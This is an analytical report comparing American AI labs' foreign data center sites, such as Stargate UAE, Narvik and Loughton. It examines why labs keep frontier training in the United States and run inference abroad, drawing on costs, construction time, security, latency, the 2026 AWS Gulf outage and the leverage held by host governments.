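| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Training GPT-5.5 | Running | 1,019,000 | 4.7 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, probably OpenAI | Training, also serving customers | Running | 769,000 | 3.6 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | Probably ByteDance | Not disclosed | Running | 584,000 | 2.7 |
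| xAI site, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | SpaceXAI | Running Grok | Framework agreement | 625,000 | 2.9 |
| Narvik, Norway, first two buildings | Probably Nscale | Microsoft | Cloud and AI services in Europe | Under construction | 265,000 | 1.2 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | Probably G42 | OpenAI, lease reportedly unsigned | Low-latency inference | Due this month, no opening announced | 253,000 | 1.2 |
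| Tata, India, first 100 megawatts | Not disclosed | OpenAI | Running OpenAI's models in India | Agreement signed | 125,000 | 0.6 |
| Loughton, Britain | Probably Nscale | Microsoft, until October | Microsoft's cloud | No power supply | 58,000 | 0.27 |
| Stargate UK, first stage | Probably Nscale | OpenAI | Running OpenAI's models for sensitive British uses | Paused | 20,000 | 0.09 |

In *Nscale outlines major UK AI infra commitment with partners*, Tomás describes the Loughton site as capacity for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for British businesses.

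The Narvik estimate comes from *Microsoft Narvik Norway* by Epoch AI, which expects both buildings to be running on 92 megawatts by the end of 2026. That date may be too early, because the estimate equals the computing power of 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, at about 8.8 H100-equivalents each, and Converge Digest reports that Microsoft's 30,000 Rubin chips are due at Narvik in 2027.

### Which sites are large enough

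A site that is too small to train one frontier model may be large enough for another. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model of May 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but labels the figure speculative. Epoch AI's largest figure for any training run is about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, probably took about 1.2 × 10²⁷, if it was trained on 100,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days. The next table shows roughly how many days each site would need to repeat these runs.

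| Site | Claude Opus 4 | Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK, first stage | 150 | 490 | 1,100 |
| Loughton | 50 | 170 | 390 |
| Tata, first 100 megawatts | 23 | 78 | 180 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 12 | 39 | 90 |
| Nusajaya | 5 | 17 | 39 |
| Abilene | 3 | 10 | 22 |

Loughton could have trained a model like Opus 4 in seven weeks. But Microsoft did not expect the chips until early 2027, and by then Loughton would have needed more than a year to match GPT-6 Astra. The first stage of Stargate UK was too small to train any of the three models in a reasonable time, except possibly Opus 4.

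Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that a gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build. If that growth continues, the largest training runs will use almost 30 times as much computation when a site opens as when construction began. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give about 3.3 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026, so GPT-6 Astra looks small by comparison. Either growth has slowed or OpenAI trained the model for longer than 90 days. If the trend has held, the first stage of Stargate UAE will be too small for the largest training runs when it opens.

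Size therefore explains why nobody planned to pretrain a frontier model at the British sites, but not the choice at Narvik, in Saudi Arabia or at the full Stargate UAE cluster.

### Cheap electricity and slow construction

Brookings describes training as "far less location-dependent" than inference. According to a Fortune (2025) article about Johor, a company can put a training run thousands of miles away, wherever power and land are cheap. By this reasoning, Narvik should have attracted training before inference, because electricity there costs 4 to 5 cents per unit, compared with up to 10 cents in other parts of Europe, according to Epoch AI.

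But the saving is small compared with the revenue from the chips. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site running all year would save about $44 million. A site of that size filled with Blackwell chips can bring in nearly $200 million a month, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so a year's saving equals about a week of revenue.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of this trade-off for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026. It compares the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries over twelve years. The model calculates revenue from a chip rental price that starts at $10 an hour, with customers using 70 percent of the available hours. It then subtracts costs and taxes and discounts future income by about 6 percent a year. In the model, the American site is worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various setbacks would remove.

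| Setback | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

Nearly all the cost of delay comes from discounting. At 6 percent, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $9.43 billion today, a loss of $570 million. The model's figure therefore seems to leave out any advantage that competitors gain during the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say this advantage matters to model developers, because more computing power leads to better models, which bring in more customers.

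Delay is probably worse for training than for inference. A data center that opens a year late can still serve customers, but if the largest training runs grow fivefold in that year, it can handle only a fifth of the share of such a run that it could have handled on time.

The model measures time to power, which is how long a project takes from approval until its chips are running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They have only moderate to low confidence in the non-US figures, and the UAE figure does not account for the war.

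These times help explain why Britain and Germany have no frontier training sites, but not why the UAE has none, since it is slightly faster than the United States. Malaysia and Norway can build quickly too. DayOne had the first two buildings at Nusajaya running within 19 months of clearing the land, according to Epoch AI. The first building at Narvik started going up in August 2025, and its cooling equipment looked complete by May 2026.

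Overall, a site in the UAE is worth only 3.5 percent more than one in the United States in the model. A short war that delayed construction by six months would make it worth 1.7 percent less than the US site, and a long war would make it worth 7.8 percent less. Except in the long war, the gap is small enough for other considerations to determine where a company builds.

Electricity prices matter more in Britain. In the model, the added cost is proportional to the price increase, so a 50 percent increase costs a 100-megawatt site $221 million and a doubling costs $441 million. British industrial prices are more than four times American ones, which would add at least $1.3 billion, more than a two-year delay would cost. Stargate UK's 16-megawatt first stage would pay about $200 million extra. OpenAI's complaint about British energy costs therefore had some basis.

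In the United States, developers often pay extra for electricity to get it sooner. Nscale plans to run its West Virginia campus on roughly 1,000 small gas generators because the usual equipment has waiting lists of several years, according to The Information. On-site generation usually costs more than grid power, but in the model it can bring an American data center online in 18 months instead of 30.

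### The advantage of adding to a large site

New chips are also more useful for pretraining at a site that is already large. If OpenAI installed another 253,000 H100-equivalents (the amount planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE) in Abilene and connected them to the existing cluster, the largest 90-day training run possible there would grow by a quarter, from 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations to 5.9 × 10²⁷. In Abu Dhabi, the same chips would form a separate cluster that could do only 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Either location would add the same inference capacity, because each copy of the model works independently.

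Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with Nscale fits this pattern. Nscale was to install about 104,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at one site in Texas (Bergen, 2025, *Nscale Plans to Build Massive Texas AI Data Center for Microsoft*) and divide another 75,000 between Britain and Norway (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Texas chips together could have done a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about 90 days, but neither the British nor the Norwegian chips could have. Microsoft did not say it chose the sizes for this reason, and it may have just taken what power was available.

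The five sites with the most planned power in Epoch AI's ranking are also in the United States, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. OpenAI's New Mexico site should reach 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. That is two and a half times the capacity planned for the full Stargate UAE cluster.

This explanation is partly circular, since the American sites are large only because companies chose to expand them. Nusajaya shows that a builder can create a very large campus abroad. But once a company has a large cluster in one place, it has good reason to keep adding to it until it has used all the electricity available there.

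### Research staff and copyright law

Where researchers work has very little effect on where companies train models, since researchers can control a training run from another country. Even the US site in Abilene, Texas, is more than 1,000 miles from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. A large training site does need electricians and technicians nearby, but so does an inference site.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that copyright law may make frontier training difficult in some countries. Britain is the clearest example, and the Getty case gave developers a reason to train elsewhere and import only the weights. But copyright law cannot be a general obstacle in Europe, since Mistral is equipping its own training cluster near Paris. No American company has publicly cited copyright as a reason not to train at Narvik or in Abu Dhabi.

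Copyright would also be less of an obstacle to reinforcement learning than to pretraining, because a site that produces rollouts needs the model and a supply of tasks, but not the books and web pages the model learned from. The main copyright question would then be whether the weights count as a copy of those works.

### Financing

Gulf money may draw training toward the Gulf, but it can also pay for American sites. According to Brookings, investors in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have used sovereign wealth to buy into AI infrastructure, and several frontier developers rely on private capital. An investor paying for a data center could insist on having it at home, though the UAE has also promised matching investment in the United States.

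Financing better explains why projects stalled. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A commitment that large would help explain why OpenAI held back in Britain, Norway and Abu Dhabi. But OpenAI also reportedly dropped the expansion at Abilene, so tight budgets affected more than foreign inference sites.

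Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing across the industry. It also calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If lenders become more cautious, companies will probably first drop the projects with the least certain customers, whether for training or inference.

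### Security

More is at risk at a training site than at an inference site, because a training site normally also holds unreleased weights, training data and training code. Brookings considers the risks of building abroad particularly serious for sites used to develop frontier models, because so much value is concentrated in one facility and losing it could quickly put the United States at a disadvantage.

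According to Brookings, drone attacks in March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centers, cutting off power and setting off fire suppression systems, which caused further damage from water. After such an attack, a cloud company can send users' requests to another region. A lab that lost its main training cluster could restart from a saved copy of the weights, but only if it had another cluster large enough.

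The war also made insurance much more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At that rate, fully insuring the $7.6 billion first stage of Stargate UAE would cost $380 million.

But the war cannot be the original reason for using Stargate UAE for inference, because the partners described it as an inference site in May 2025, nine months before the fighting began. They may already have worried about theft or depending on a foreign government, but they did not say so.

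Security concerns don't explain Narvik either, because Norway is a NATO member and the Biden administration's rule on AI chips would have let American companies train there without special permission. Among the foreign sites, these concerns apply mainly to the Gulf. They probably mattered most where neither location had a clear economic advantage, as with the UAE and the United States.

### Customers

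Local demand best explains why companies run inference abroad. A customer that must have its data processed in India or the UAE will not buy a service that runs only in Texas. Customers don't need training to be local, since a finished model is equally useful wherever the developer trained it.

In the Carnegie model, raising revenue by 5 percent increases a site's value by about 8.5 percent, or $850 million for the American example. About 3 percent more revenue would therefore make up for a year's delay. A site in a slower country can be the better investment if it attracts even a small group of customers who would otherwise buy nothing.

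Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compared what Google and Amazon charged for older Nvidia chips in different countries in January 2026. Most prices were within 10 percent of one another, but those in South Korea were 23 percent higher. If that premium lasted, it would far outweigh the disadvantage of South Korea's slow construction. It would be a reason to build there for inference but not for training, because a lab training its own model gains nothing from high local prices.

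These estimates assume that customers use the site's full capacity. That is plausible for the first stages in Britain and India, but local demand does not explain why the planned cluster in the UAE is so large.

Some people in host countries prefer this division too. The Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organization, argues that Britain should spread the use of AI through society rather than try to compete in training frontier models.

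### How much latency matters

Companies often give latency as a reason for building near users, but analysts disagree about its importance. Brookings calls inference latency-sensitive and says placing it near users can improve performance and reduce bandwidth costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say latency is "not a significant factor in most AI use" today, though they expect it to matter more in the future.

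The table compares typical round-trip times on commercial networks with the time a model takes to answer.

| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Signal from London to New York and back | 0.07 seconds |
| Signal from London to Texas and back | 0.11 seconds |
| Signal from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back | 0.2 seconds |
| Large model begins its answer | 0.5 to 2 seconds |
| Model writes 500 tokens at 60 tokens per second | 8 seconds |
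| Reasoning model works on a hard question | 10 seconds to several minutes |

A user in Abu Dhabi would therefore save about a fifth of a second on an answer that takes eight seconds or more. The saving applies once per answer, not once per token, because the server sends tokens continuously. An agent may exchange messages with the user's computer many times during a task. A hundred exchanges with a server in Virginia would add 20 seconds, but if the model takes 10 seconds each time, the task would take about 17 minutes anyway.

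Bandwidth is not much of a problem for text either, since 500 tokens take up about 2 kilobytes. Brookings' point about bandwidth is stronger for generated video, which is much larger.

Latency matters much more in spoken conversation, where people usually leave only about 0.2 seconds between speakers. A round trip from Abu Dhabi to Virginia would use up all of that time before the model began computing a reply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect similar problems with live translation, industrial robots and self-driving cars when the computation is too heavy to run on the device.

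Phillips-Robins and colleagues are closer to the truth for the chat and agent services that make up most current use. Company practice supports their view, since Amazon and Anthropic often reserve the right to process a request in another country. A light signal covers the 2,000-mile radius advertised for Stargate UAE in about 16 milliseconds, much faster than a chatbot needs. Rules on where data can go are a stronger reason than latency to run ordinary AI services in the UAE.

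### Rollouts on foreign inference chips

A foreign inference site could start helping to train frontier models without any change to the building, by producing rollouts when customer demand is lowest. If half of a site's 250,000 H100-equivalents were idle for eight hours every night, its spare capacity would average about 42,000 H100-equivalents over the day, more than Mistral's cluster near Paris.

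The connection to the United States would be fast enough. Sending a new version of the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds. If the lab updated the model every ten minutes, the transfers would occupy the link less than a seventh of the time. A 50,000-token rollout is about 200 kilobytes, so the link could carry a million of them back in 16 seconds.

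The bigger obstacle is that the site would need the weights of an unreleased model. A lab might accept the risk of sending them to a site run by Microsoft in Norway but refuse if a local company owned the servers. The lab may also have enough capacity at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their model that companies train on new chips and later use them for inference. If so, labs will have a growing stock of older chips in the United States that can produce rollouts.

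Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a site was producing rollouts or serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development and inference for its users, but the estimate does not break this down by country. No American lab appears to have said whether it produces rollouts abroad.

Pretraining could also spread to foreign sites if developers needed more chips than one country could easily provide. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer, developers may spread them over more clusters. The 16 terabits per second in the earlier example would use roughly a twentieth of the capacity of one of the largest transatlantic cables. Training across the Atlantic is technically possible, but a company would probably connect its American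 sites first.

### American power shortages and local opposition

Chinese developers moved much of their training abroad because they could not get enough of the best chips at home. American developers can get the chips but may run short of electricity. AI data centers will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The United States added the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of constant supply between 2000 and 2023.

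Equipment is also scarce. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. Better use of the existing grid could avoid some of the shortage. The International Energy Agency calculates that the United States and the European Union could together accommodate 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those sites reduced their demand 1 percent of the time.

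Local opposition could slow construction further. Brookings reports that some American counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centers and that bills for statewide bans are advancing with bipartisan support. In the Carnegie model, an extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

Even then, inference might move abroad before training. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so an even split between training and inference would have put around 870,000 on inference. If the company moved half of its inference from the United States to sites near foreign users, it would free about 435,000 for other work. Those chips would be spread across several sites, so they would be more useful for rollouts and experiments than for one large pretraining run. Training would be more likely to move if a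 lab needed a new site of several gigawatts and could get the power sooner in Canada or the Gulf.

Other countries have similar constraints. Eastern Eye reported that the local council in Loughton wanted proof that the data center would not raise residents' electricity bills. In July, Nscale was reportedly considering natural gas for the site because its 90-megawatt grid connection would be late, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. The UAE can direct its state utilities to give AI priority, but the full 5-gigawatt campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

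## What a host government gains from inference and from training capacity

A government that hosts a large American data center can tax it, inspect it or cut off its power. How much influence this gives depends partly on whether the chips are used for inference or training. Stopping inference hurts users, many of whom are probably the host's own residents, and the company can serve the others from elsewhere if it has spare chips. Stopping a training run hurts few people nearby and delays the company's next model, but the delay is short if the company has another cluster of similar size. The largest clusters are in the United States, so no host appears able to cause a long delay yet.

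### Interrupting inference

Suppose a company serves its users from ten data centers of equal capacity, and a host government shuts one down. If all ten were running at 80 percent of capacity, the other nine can take over the work by running at 89 percent. If they were running at 95 percent, the company has to turn away about 5 percent of requests or make users wait. The company can therefore absorb a shutdown as long as the share of capacity it loses is no larger than the share that was idle.

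Customers who need their data processed in the host country are harder to move to data centers elsewhere. In the UAE, these customers include the Abu Dhabi government, which uses OpenAI's models on local chips to help check food imports. If the UAE switched off those chips, it would interrupt its own import checks. A user in India would probably get an answer from another country without noticing.

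A host could avoid some of this damage by blocking only foreign traffic and leaving domestic service running. A threat to do this would be easier to believe, and it would matter more if the UAE became the large exporter of AI services that G42 hopes for. But the company could respond by withdrawing its models from the country.

### Interrupting a training run

During a training run, developers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the other numbers that the training software needs to resume. At 14 bytes per weight, a common figure, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can send it abroad in about 19 minutes. A lab that did this every hour would lose less than an hour and a half of work in a sudden shutdown, provided it also kept copies of its training data and code elsewhere.

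The lab then needs chips. The time to finish is:

Days to finish = days remaining × capacity lost ÷ replacement capacity

The table applies this to a 90-day run that a host stops halfway through. It assumes OpenAI could immediately clear other work from the replacement cluster.

| Cluster lost (H100-equivalents) | Replacement (H100-equivalents) | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first stage (253,000) | A quarter of Abilene (255,000) | 45 |
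| Stargate UAE, full cluster (2,021,000) | All of Abilene (1,019,000) | 89 |
| Stargate UAE, full cluster (2,021,000) | New Mexico site, planned for late 2028 (5,100,000) | 18 |

Losing the first stage would barely delay the model. If Abilene were the only alternative, losing the full cluster would delay the model by 44 days, and OpenAI would have to stop everything else at Abilene for three months. Its users or its experiments would then suffer too.

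A host risks less harm to its own residents by threatening to halt a training run than by threatening to stop inference, because few of them depend on an unfinished model. The threat would probably work only once, though, because a lab that lost a run would have little reason to start another in the same country. An inference provider would have more reason to return, since it would still have customers there.

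A site that produces rollouts gives the host government less leverage. If a lab lost a site that supplied a fifth of the rollouts for a run and could not replace that capacity, training would continue more slowly, because the remaining sites would take 25 percent longer to produce the same number of rollouts.

### The Amazon outage in the Gulf

The best evidence on how quickly companies can replace lost computing capacity comes from the outage after Iran struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers on March 1, 2026. Drones hit two in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby.

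AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. The zones are physically separate but within 60 miles of one another, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). If one data center fails, others in its zone normally take over its work. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

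The drone strikes affected roughly 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. These included EC2, which rents out servers; S3, which stores files; and DynamoDB, a database service, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). The strikes also affected companies that build on AWS, such as Snowflake, which sells data software. Snowflake warned in its incident log, *AWS* (2026), that customers in the region might be unable to sign in or run queries.

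On March 3, AWS told customers to move their work out of the Middle East immediately, restore it from backups in other regions and redirect their traffic, according to CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. AWS suggested the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific, depending on how much delay the customer could accept and where its data was allowed to go.

Some customers recovered within days. The ride-hailing company Careem said it was fully operational that Tuesday, two days after the strikes, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. The business news site EnterpriseAM moved to another AWS region and filled in the missing data from its own computers, according to its article *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank took 48 hours to restore its mobile banking, although its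 branches and cash machines kept working. The bank gave no cause, so the connection to AWS is unconfirmed (Khan, 2026, *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*).

The UAE normally requires banks to keep customers' data in the country, but its central bank issued short-term certificates that let them send some of it abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Without that exception, the rule could have left banks dependent on damaged data centers.

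The buildings took far longer to recover than the customers did. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Some work still ran normally there, but AWS had stopped charging customers in the region (Heise's *After drone attack*). In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

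On September 15, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Work on the other two UAE zones was continuing, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS said most customers had already re-established themselves in other regions (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS does not appear to have announced a full reopening since.

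Customers could leave quickly if they had a copy of their data elsewhere and Amazon had spare servers for them. A lab whose training run stopped in Abu Dhabi would similarly need a checkpoint abroad and an idle cluster. The outage is good evidence that the checkpoint matters, because customers without outside copies permanently lost data.

Amazon's experience in the Gulf is much weaker evidence that a lab would find the cluster it needs. The damaged sites were general cloud data centers, and no lab is known to have trained a frontier model at them. A bank or a ride-hailing app needs relatively few servers. Amazon could spread its Gulf customers over more than 30 other regions, but it could not spread a pretraining run that way. AI chips may also be harder to find at short notice than ordinary servers. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people underestimate how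 scarce inference capacity is.

The outage also differs from one that a host might cause deliberately. The UAE wanted service restored and relaxed its rules to help, but Amazon could not get its damaged buildings back by making concessions. A government that wanted to put pressure on an American company could refuse to relax its rules, and it could end the disruption whenever the company gave in.

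### Whether a small share of world capacity matters

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI computing to members of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They argue that a host with even a single-digit share of the world's supply could probably "inflict real costs" if it could credibly take that share offline. Their case is strongest when chips are scarce. Oil importers can draw on reserves for months, but nobody can stockpile AI answers, and businesses that depend on AI agents could not quickly do without them. A small shortage could then raise prices for everyone, including customers who had never used the host's data centers.

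This argument depends little on whether the site was used for training or inference, because chips can switch between the two. A company that lost a training site could move chips from inference to finish the run, but its customers would then face the shortage.

Stargate UAE could reach such a share only at large scale. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year from about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, it would reach 80 million by the end of 2027, and the full Stargate UAE cluster would provide about 2.5 percent of it. The whole 5-gigawatt campus would provide about 13 percent at the same computing power per megawatt, but it is unlikely to be finished by then.

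If customers across the industry used 70 percent of the available chip hours, as the Carnegie model assumes, companies could on average absorb a loss of 2.5 percent, or even 13 percent. They would have less to spare at the busiest times, and a company short of chips might not be able to use a competitor's idle ones.

A host that shut down a data center would also lose more than the comparison with oil suggests. An exporter can sell a withheld barrel next year, but unused chip time can't be sold later. Based on Carnegie's revenue estimate for Blackwell chips, idling a gigawatt of capacity would forfeit nearly $2 billion a month. If G42 owned the chips and OpenAI stopped paying rent, much of that loss would fall on G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls. A host would therefore find it hard to threaten a long shutdown credibly, though it might accept the cost for a few weeks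 in a serious dispute.

### Concentrated training clusters abroad

Brookings is more concerned about training. It warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the hosts could gain "structural leverage" over US technology and economic policy and use it in a diplomatic dispute. Moving the work elsewhere would be expensive, so the United States could not escape the pressure quickly.

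Brookings compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. It calls the comparison imperfect and doubts that AI data centers will ever become as concentrated. But large training clusters are also slow and costly to rebuild, and the United States might have to commit to defending the countries that host them.

The risk would be greatest if several labs trained at the same foreign campus. A shutdown would stop all their runs at once, and the labs would compete for the same spare chips in the United States. If there were not enough, they would have to wait for new sites, and a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. The host government could therefore delay a generation of American models, though Abu Dhabi is far from being able to do so today.

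A host might gain as much from American protection as from being able to threaten a shutdown. A small state with dangerous neighbors has good reason to host something the US cannot do without. An inference site would be less useful for this than a training site, because the company could serve most of its users from elsewhere. But hosting an American company may also have made the UAE and Bahrain more attractive targets. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

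### What the company and its home government can withhold

Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that a data center run by a foreign company does not give the host government control over the models trained there. The chips and networking equipment would still come from abroad, and a model running locally would fall behind without the provider's updates.

This dependence affects governments that host inference most. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, customers in every country lost access for almost three weeks. A government that uses an American model to run its ministries has to consider the risk of losing access before it enters a dispute with the provider. A government that hosts only a training cluster has no such service to lose, though the company can still move elsewhere and the US government can refuse to license replacement chips.

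Tenants can leave most easily before they sign, when they have not yet committed any money and the host has little hold over them. OpenAI stepped back from its British and Norwegian projects before signing, and in September it had reportedly still not signed its lease in Abu Dhabi.

Once the chips are in place, the host government gains bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into the country than one that serves it from another continent. They say its demands could include taxes, local partners, data residency and knowledge sharing.

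Some of the capital invested in a data center can later leave the host country. Computing equipment accounts for about 80 percent of the capital cost of a current AI data center, according to Bank of America research, and a company could in principle ship it out. The host could stop the equipment at the border, but companies replace chips every three to six years, so the equipment it kept would lose value quickly.

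Whether a data center is used for training or inference affects some of these demands more than others. A tax on the building or its electricity raises the same amount either way. Data residency rules mainly concern inference, because it processes customers' data. Hosting training could give a government a say in how developers make a model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that provide the infrastructure to have a substantial say over safety tests and the values built into models. This seems optimistic for a small country, because a lab that disliked the conditions could train elsewhere without losing customers. A government with a large market, however, could demand the same tests as a condition of selling the finished model there.

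### Jurisdiction over a data center

Under the territorial principle of international law, a host government may regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. If Oracle and OpenAI operate Stargate UAE as planned, both the UAE and the United States will have a claim to regulate what happens there.

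The two claims could conflict. If the UAE ordered OpenAI to hand over users' conversations and an American court forbade it, the company would have to disobey one of them. The UAE could send police into the building, while the United States could fine the company or prosecute its executives. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on a government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

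American companies run much of the computing capacity outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the country, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share was 56 percent by value. The true share could be higher, because they could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the total value. Their data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before OpenAI and its partners announced any of the foreign Stargate sites.

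Hosting probably adds less to a government's legal reach over inference than over training. A government can already argue that an AI service used by its residents has substantial effects in the country, even if the chips are in Texas. A model still in training has no users, so the host country may be the only one besides the company's home country with a clear claim to regulate the training run.
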